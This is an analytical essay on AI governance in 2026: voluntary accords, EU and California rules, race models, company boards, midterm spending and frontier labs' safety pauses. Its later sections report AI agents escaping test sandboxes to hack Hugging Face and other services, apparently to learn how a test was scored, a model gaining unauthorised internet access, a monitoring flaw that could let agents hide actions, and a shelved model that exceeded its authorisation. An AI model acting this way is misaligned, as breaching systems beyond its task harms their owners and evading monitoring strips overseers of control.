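A government's authority looks weaker when officials don't know they need to act. During 2026, OpenAI's agents reached US government websites and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and officials learned of it late. Officials who haven't heard about an intrusion cannot investigate it, protect the people whose records are at risk or order the company to stop. Anthropic, by contrast, had refused the Department of War openly, so Hegseth could respond the next day.

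People expect their government to keep medical records safe, so a breach harms output legitimacy even if the agents took nothing. Late notice adds to the damage because ministers cannot answer to the public for an event they have not heard of. Australia's parliament can call witnesses and its regulators can penalise OpenAI's local operations, but OpenAI is an American company, so inspectors would need American help to examine the systems where the agents were running.

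A duty to report incidents would help only if it covered the right ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent's unintended access to a government website might fall outside it if nobody was hurt. A better rule for these cases would require the company to tell the affected system's owner within a day or two of discovering the access, even if the agent did no harm.

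Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes other intrusions in a wave of autonomous cybersecurity breaches, including one in July in which many AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, then opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Existing law gives the FTC this binding power, but an investigation that starts after a breach cannot give officials the early warning they lacked.

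### Binding rules and the White House Accord

On 29 September, the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

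The companies promised four layers of checks. Internal controls would monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to stop the models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would make sure the controls worked, an independent outside auditor would assess them, and a committee of independent directors would review the audits and enforce any corrections. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although the president called it "morally binding".

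CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord met officials on 3 December. They agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. These dates make the promises easier to check. But a company could meet all the December deadlines before an auditor had examined any models, so meeting them would be weak evidence that the accord has made anyone safer.

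The European Union has much stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. American states have legislated too. California's law is the clearest comparison, and Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
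|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| What officials can require | Documents, access for evaluations, and restriction or recall of a model | Published safety plans and incident reports | Nothing |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Who can check the officials | EU courts | State courts | Nobody, since officials give no orders |

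The size of a penalty also matters. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue. The fine alone would not deter the company, but the state could still embarrass it by taking it to court.

The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training the model in the United States or using it internally. Its powers are also new. A company might respond to them by delaying its European release, which would leave European hospitals and ministries with older tools. Still, companies know the rules in advance and can appeal the Commission's decisions. A fine from the Commission would therefore be easier to defend than the punishment Hegseth announced before having officials write the justification.

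Companies can currently leave the accord at any time, but their voluntary promises can still acquire some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed in public to have working controls. The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, and its report is due around the start of February 2027. If it recommends binding audits, the accord may become the basis for a law.

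### When a government might take over a company

Under nationalisation, a government would control AI development directly instead of bargaining with companies or regulating them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to step in once they saw superintelligence as decisive for national security and realised that start-ups could not protect it from spies. He thought the government might work through defence contracts rather than buy the companies outright. Forethought instead saw a company's own growing power as the trigger for government intervention.

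The events of 2026 suggest that whether a government compels a company to serve it also depends on whether it has a good alternative supplier. Hegseth raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to serve the military, but he was able to blacklist it instead because he had other companies to buy from. If Anthropic had been the only company that could provide what the department needed, excluding it would have hurt the department more than the company, and compulsion would have looked more attractive. A war or a major AI-enabled attack would increase the pressure, since officials would have less time to negotiate and courts might be more reluctant to interfere. In its April decision, the D.C. Circuit already gave weight to an active conflict.

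The president might also need Congress to act first. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so. Anthropic relied on this precedent for the one major claim it lost, but seizing a company would go much further than telling agencies to stop using its product. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government could use it to force a company to supply a model on terms the company had rejected.

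Public ownership is compatible with democracy, and elected officials might be more accountable than a chief executive. The objection is that it would concentrate more power in the executive, which already commands the army and the police, and so make the kind of presidential coup that Davidson describes easier. Because the company in the Department of War dispute was independent, it could refuse to help with mass surveillance, explain why in public and sue when the government punished it. The managers of a nationalised developer would work for the president, who could replace any who refused.

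A government could reduce this danger by making sure no single official controlled the models. Congress could give an independent board the power to approve major changes to them, let inspectors report directly to legislators and courts, and keep private competitors in business. It could also set legal limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons before any government takeover. Without such limits, a president who controlled the company could order the uses that Anthropic refused, and all of them might be lawful.

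## The argument that commercial position decides what AI companies do

A private AI company can refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did, but it still has to satisfy the people who pay for its computers. On the descriptive reading of the counter-view, this dependence on funders explains most of what frontier developers do. The argument has three premises.

1. Frontier development needs so much capital that only expected profit can attract it.
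2. A company that slows down loses ground to its competitors.
3. Harm to governments falls mostly on people outside the company.

Therefore, such harm will rarely change what a company does in the near term.

"Near-term" covers decisions about what to train, release and sell over the next year or two. A company has already committed much of its spending for that period, and a competitor a few months behind could overtake it. Premise 3 is weaker over decades, because AI companies also need courts that enforce contracts and customers who can pay.

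The word "rarely" allows for cases where someone, for example a regulator, a large customer or the company's own staff, penalizes the company for the harm. Those cases fit the argument, since the company is still protecting its commercial position. A company that gave up a large sum to protect a government, with no prospect of recovering the money, would be evidence against the argument.

### How much capital a frontier developer needs

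Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, against $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent heavily on short-term computing power. These interim figures come from Anthropic's own filing and are best treated as unaudited, as such figures usually are.

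Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, would not quite cover the first year's payments, let alone salaries. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion from the share sale. Together, these would cover about three years of payments at the first year's rate, but less than a quarter of the total commitment.

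Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of several months, but it would struggle to survive several years without growth unless its suppliers released it from their contracts. One supplier, Amazon, owns a stake in Anthropic worth over $100 billion and will receive at least $110 billion from it over ten years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also pay up to $120.5 billion to another supplier, SpaceXAI, which is one of its competitors.

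Investors expect growth too. The market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If a pause made investors slightly less optimistic and the share price fell by 1%, shareholders would lose about $20 billion. Premise 1 applies less strictly to Google, which can pay for AI out of its other businesses, though its shareholders also expect a return.

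### A model of the race

Anthropic seems to accept premise 2. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this kind of competition affects safety.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

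c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A larger μ makes the race depend more on ability and reduces what a team gains by taking risks.

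Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more likely to fail if it does. Teams keep cutting until these two effects cancel out. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, this happens when:

s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take complete precautions. Otherwise, every team would do better if they all took complete precautions, but a team that did so alone would probably lose.

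The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

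Making every team's capability public also increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. A leader with a comfortable lead can be careful, which is similar to Cotra's point that a lead gives a company time for safety work.

### Assumptions that real companies break

The model has one prize and one winner, but AI companies earn money throughout the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and those that skip safety work may be caught and lose that round's income. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and one doubles its speed by skipping safety work. Its share rises from a half to two-thirds. If its chance of being caught in a given round is more than one in four, it can expect to earn less than before, ignoring the cost of safety work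 and any final prize. Frequent enough inspections could therefore make skipping safety work unprofitable.

Customers can also reward safety. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often cannot judge the risks. The discussion paper also warns that outsiders see less of what goes wrong when companies use AI mainly for their own work. Demand for safety also covers only some harms. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but it has no commercial reason to pay extra for one that protects elections.

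*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that respond to each other over time. Each continually chooses how fast to advance, and going too far beyond what safety research can handle risks a disaster. When the danger is moderate, both racing and pausing can be stable. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if safety research is faster, the danger is higher or the companies are more patient, but racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can. If two equally matched companies get too far past the safe level, they stop pausing and race.

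The risk may have to be very high before safety is the only stable choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players are each either always safe or always unsafe, and unsafe players risk losing everything. If that risk is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, they could settle on both being safe or both being unsafe. Above 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, so they are not estimates for real companies.

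The finding about information may also reverse when companies can cooperate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams have no agreement to monitor, so they use knowledge of a rival's position only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that had agreed to slow down would need that knowledge to catch cheating.

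Premise 2 is therefore true of a company that slows down alone, but much less so if its competitors slow down as well.

The model also leaves out premise 3, because it includes only the competing teams. A real disaster would harm many people who had no chance of winning, so the gap between what companies choose and what everyone else would want is probably wider than the model implies.

### A pause that the company would reject

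In an invented example, a company is considering a pause that would cost it $20 billion but avoid a 1% chance of a disaster. The disaster would cost the company $1 trillion and society as a whole $30 trillion. The pause saves the company an expected $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion), which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't pause. It saves society an expected $300 billion, so society would want the pause even if delays to new medicines and other benefits raised the cost to $200 billion.

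The company would pause only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 2%. If the pause cost society the same $20 billion, society would want the pause if the chance was above about 0.07%. Between those two probabilities, even a company that calculated honestly and correctly would take a risk that society would reject.

Making the company liable for the damage would help only up to a point, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Even a company worth $2 trillion would expect to lose only $20 billion, exactly the cost of the pause. Insurance may not cover the rest. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic told investors it might be unable to insure against the damages from a catastrophe. The company's expected loss would be smaller still if it became too big to fail, as CNAS fears one provider might, because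 the government would then have to rescue it.

The result also depends on what competitors do. If they all paused too, customers would have nowhere else to go, so the cost to the company might fall to $8 billion and it would choose to pause. If they carried on and could cause the same disaster, the company's pause might reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be worth $2 billion to the company and $60 billion to society.

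This calculation accounts for gradual damage to a government even less well than it does for a sudden disaster. If AI weakened elections over ten years, courts would struggle to decide which company was responsible or how much it owed. A company's expected loss could then be close to zero even if the harm to everyone else was large.

### Boards with a duty to the public

Some AI companies have legal structures meant to protect decisions like this from commercial pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They could therefore lawfully give up profit to avoid weakening a government, but they could also decide that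 growth served humanity better. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for failing to balance these interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the structure permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable for doing so.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply some of that accountability. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, describe a group of experts who gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The Trust now has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can elect and remove the directors who could.

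Accounts differ on how many directors the trustees control. The Tech Portal reports that they elect four of the seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports in more detail that the Trust elects three directors on its own and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If this is right, the Trust has a reliable majority only while the founders accept its nominee.

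The seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees agree. This arrangement ends only once fewer than three founders remain, and he expects the Trust to run the company after that.

The founders' votes also prevent investors from removing Dario Amodei for ordering a costly pause. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Commercial pressure on Anthropic therefore comes less from shareholders' votes than from its computing contracts, its customers and employees who own shares. A determined chief executive could resist this pressure for a while, so premise 1 leaves him more choice than it first appears to.

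OpenAI's structure gives a non-profit more formal power. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits on questions of safety and security. But at first, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a large financial interest in growth.

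OpenAI's history shows that legal power over a company may not be enough to control it. In November 2023, its non-profit board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's money and computers, offered them jobs. The board could not keep the company together without Altman, and he was back within five days.

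Sarah Kreps, who ran an experiment that sent AI-written letters to legislators' offices, told reporters that the real test for Anthropic will come when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation do not make a pause less costly. They allow directors to accept the cost, and OpenAI's also gives them a way to block a release, but no government or electorate chooses the people who decide.

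### Money in the 2026 midterms

Companies can also try to change the rules they work under. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Such efforts directly affect democratic control because they influence which laws legislators pass and who gets elected.

In the 2026 US midterms, people with financial stakes in AI funded both sides of the debate over AI, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

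| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
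| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours stricter rules, spent over $1 million against two candidates, who both lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Some donors gave much more outside these groups. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

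Leading the Future won a higher share of its races, but many of its candidates had safe seats, so this does not show that its money was more effective. Its clearest success was the defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. The other side spent more in that race, so money alone cannot explain the result. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina.

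Winning candidates did not always support their donors' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. The committees also became wary of appearing in close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, as the public turned against data centres and worried about jobs. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

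These results suggest that AI money could not simply buy Congress in 2026. But blocking a law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so opponents of regulation need only 41 senators. A threat can also work without showing up in election results, if a legislator drops a bill after seeing what happened to Bores. The sums were also small for the industry, since a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue takes in $63 million about every eight hours.

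The spending was legal, so it passes the first part of Beetham's test. It still weakens input legitimacy if legislators listen more to a few donors than to voters, whichever side the donors are on. Public First's donors may sincerely want safer AI, but a company that already meets strict standards can also gain from a law that raises its competitors' costs.

Employees limited some of this spending. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after many OpenAI staff objected to the group's part in the Bores race. AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, so employees can make harm to democracy bad for business even when customers and investors don't care about it.

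### The claim that success buys influence

AI companies often reply that they need commercial success in order to make AI safer. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, hire the best researchers and have some influence over competitors and legislators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei linked the company's stronger finances to its "resolve to do the right thing". If they are right, a company that pauses and falls behind may leave the frontier to less careful rivals.

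This reasoning could justify almost any profitable decision. Releasing a model early, skipping a test, and fighting a law that would raise costs all bring in revenue, and a company can always describe revenue as future influence. It would never have to use that influence, because it could always expect to have more next year.

The reply also leaves out that a company's presence can make everyone hurry. Suppose the risk of disaster would be 10% without the company. Its influence lowers the risk by three percentage points, but the added hurry raises it by two. The risk falls to 9%, so the company is right to compete. If the hurry adds four points instead, the risk rises to 11% and the company makes things worse. Its revenue could be the same in both cases, so commercial success is not evidence that the reply is true.

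Several companies can make the same reply at once. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the *Indian Express*, observe that each company can consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. If OpenAI and Anthropic each justify moving faster by citing the danger of the other winning, both will speed up, and at least one of them must be wrong about which company would be safer in the lead.

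To make the claim testable, a company would have to say in advance which results would make it give up revenue, how much, and who outside the company would check. Amodei partly did this when he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, but he left that judgment to the company. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also makes clear that Anthropic will slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

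The claim has some support, because Anthropic kept its two limits on military use when it stood to lose billions of dollars. Its valuable product helped it refuse to drop them, which fits the reply's prediction. But a company that can hold out against the Department of War over surveillance could also resist a safety law, because commercial success gives a company influence over the government whatever its aims.

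## What AI companies' decisions in 2026 show

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed their safety rules, paused training and held back models, and they published reasons for most of these decisions. Costly precautions are consistent with the commercial argument, as long as the company expects to lose more without them.

### A decision that would count against the argument

Almost any decision can look good for business if "business" includes reputation and the distant future, so it helps to fix a test before looking at the cases. A decision would count against the commercial argument if it met four conditions:

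- It cost the company significant revenue or time.
- Competitors did not do the same, so the company lost ground to them.
- The company made it before a regulator, court or likely lawsuit gave it a reason to.
- Any gain in reputation was too small to explain it.

A company might cancel a legal, profitable chatbot for election campaigns, tell nobody, and let a competitor take the customers.

A decision that fails the test doesn't show whether the motive was commercial, since being careful can be both right and profitable. A company that weakened a safeguard and gave competition as the reason would support the argument more clearly.

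### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, but Anthropic did not mention that dispute when it explained the change.

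Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition".

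This closely matches premise 2 of the commercial argument, that a company falls behind its competitors if it slows down. But a company that cared only about safety could reason the same way, because pausing wouldn't make anyone safer if it only changed who was in the lead.

The timing looks more suspicious, because a sceptic could say that Anthropic dropped the pledge just as it was about to become burdensome. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was getting harder to be confident about this (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). However, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write an analysis of the risk that its models pursue the wrong goals, and it had already published one. The requirements it thought might be impossible were at higher levels.

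In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their precautions. It promises nothing if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut safety, according to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, released in April, that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version, it states that it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but this is not binding.

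The new policy puts some checks on using competition as an excuse. If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is the risk that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request outside reviews. In July, though, Anthropic stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the unredacted reports, and it now requires only that at least 200 employees do. Staff can object only to risks they know about, and Brockman's withdrawn donation at OpenAI shows that staff objections can matter.

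Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. The change is strong evidence for the commercial argument, because Anthropic loosened a rule and named competition as a reason. But it is only evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise, and six months later the company paused some training even though its new policy did not clearly require it to.

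### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires when it finds them. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

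These conditions would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If its safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor released a similar model that blocked only 60%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 70% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and the more harm the competitor's model already does, the smaller OpenAI's addition will seem. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards.

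As one would expect from the commercial argument, the clause shows that OpenAI planned for the possibility that competition would affect its safety requirements, but not that this has happened. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its two main posts about the safety of its Astra models in August and September 2026, and it was tightening its safeguards at the time.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

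In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

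OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then slowed its work in stages. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. On 7 August, OpenAI added stricter rules for Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack, because tests suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

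In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic described the pause more narrowly, as applying to its higher-risk training environments.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

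| Pause | What stopped | How long | What customers could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Its existing Claude models |
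| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol from around this time |

All three of these pauses have ended. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its later statement that it had resumed training its frontier models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for this work. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

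Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified this.

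### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. The lead formula used earlier for Cotra's argument gives a rough estimate of the effect of its two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days. If capability doubles every four months, a competitor that kept working for those 25 days would gain a factor of about 1.15 in capability over a company that stopped completely. This probably overestimates the effect of the pauses themselves, because OpenAI continued some training during the summer.

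If capability doubled every month, the same 25-day pause would set a company back by a factor of nearly 1.8. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what these companies would do during a burst of AI-driven progress, when stopping would be more important and would set them back much further.

OpenAI's new monitoring may cost more in the long run. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion running such models would spend about another $200 million monitoring them, and would have to keep paying after training resumed.

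The pauses meet the condition about cost, but it is less clear that they meet the one about competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training that summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. But OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks before Anthropic announced its own, so OpenAI may not have known Anthropic was also slowing down.

The other two conditions are clearly not met. A company whose software breaks into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, even if no official has threatened it yet. Customers would also hesitate to give an agent access to their files if its developer had carried on as normal after such an attack. Premise 3 of the commercial argument is that harm falls mostly on outsiders, but in this case much of it would have fallen on the company, so a purely commercial company could well have paused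 too.

The pauses weaken a claim that defenders of the commercial argument often make, that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested this. A few months later, two companies slowed down for weeks without any announced agreement or order. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter, which included its pause, was slightly higher than for the previous two quarters combined. That revenue came from models it had already trained, so any loss from the delay would appear later, but the short pause did not endanger the company.

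### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This looks like a better counterexample than the pauses, because withholding a model close to release directly gives up sales.

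OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra partly on its result in a test of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which was based on the Hugging Face attack and measured whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Releasing a successor less than two months later that was worse at staying within its limits would have undermined this selling point.

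The loss was also limited. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, a few weeks after Astra's launch. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of difficult professional work at less than a third of the cost. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* adds that OpenAI charged 20% less for it. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month or two for an upgrade. Anthropic kept releasing models in the meantime, so OpenAI took some competitive risk.

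An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. A company that uses an agent to run its payroll does not want it to break into the bank's systems when a payment fails. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model would count against the commercial argument only if OpenAI had expected to make money from the model despite such failures. Internal sales forecasts could show whether it did, but OpenAI has not published any.

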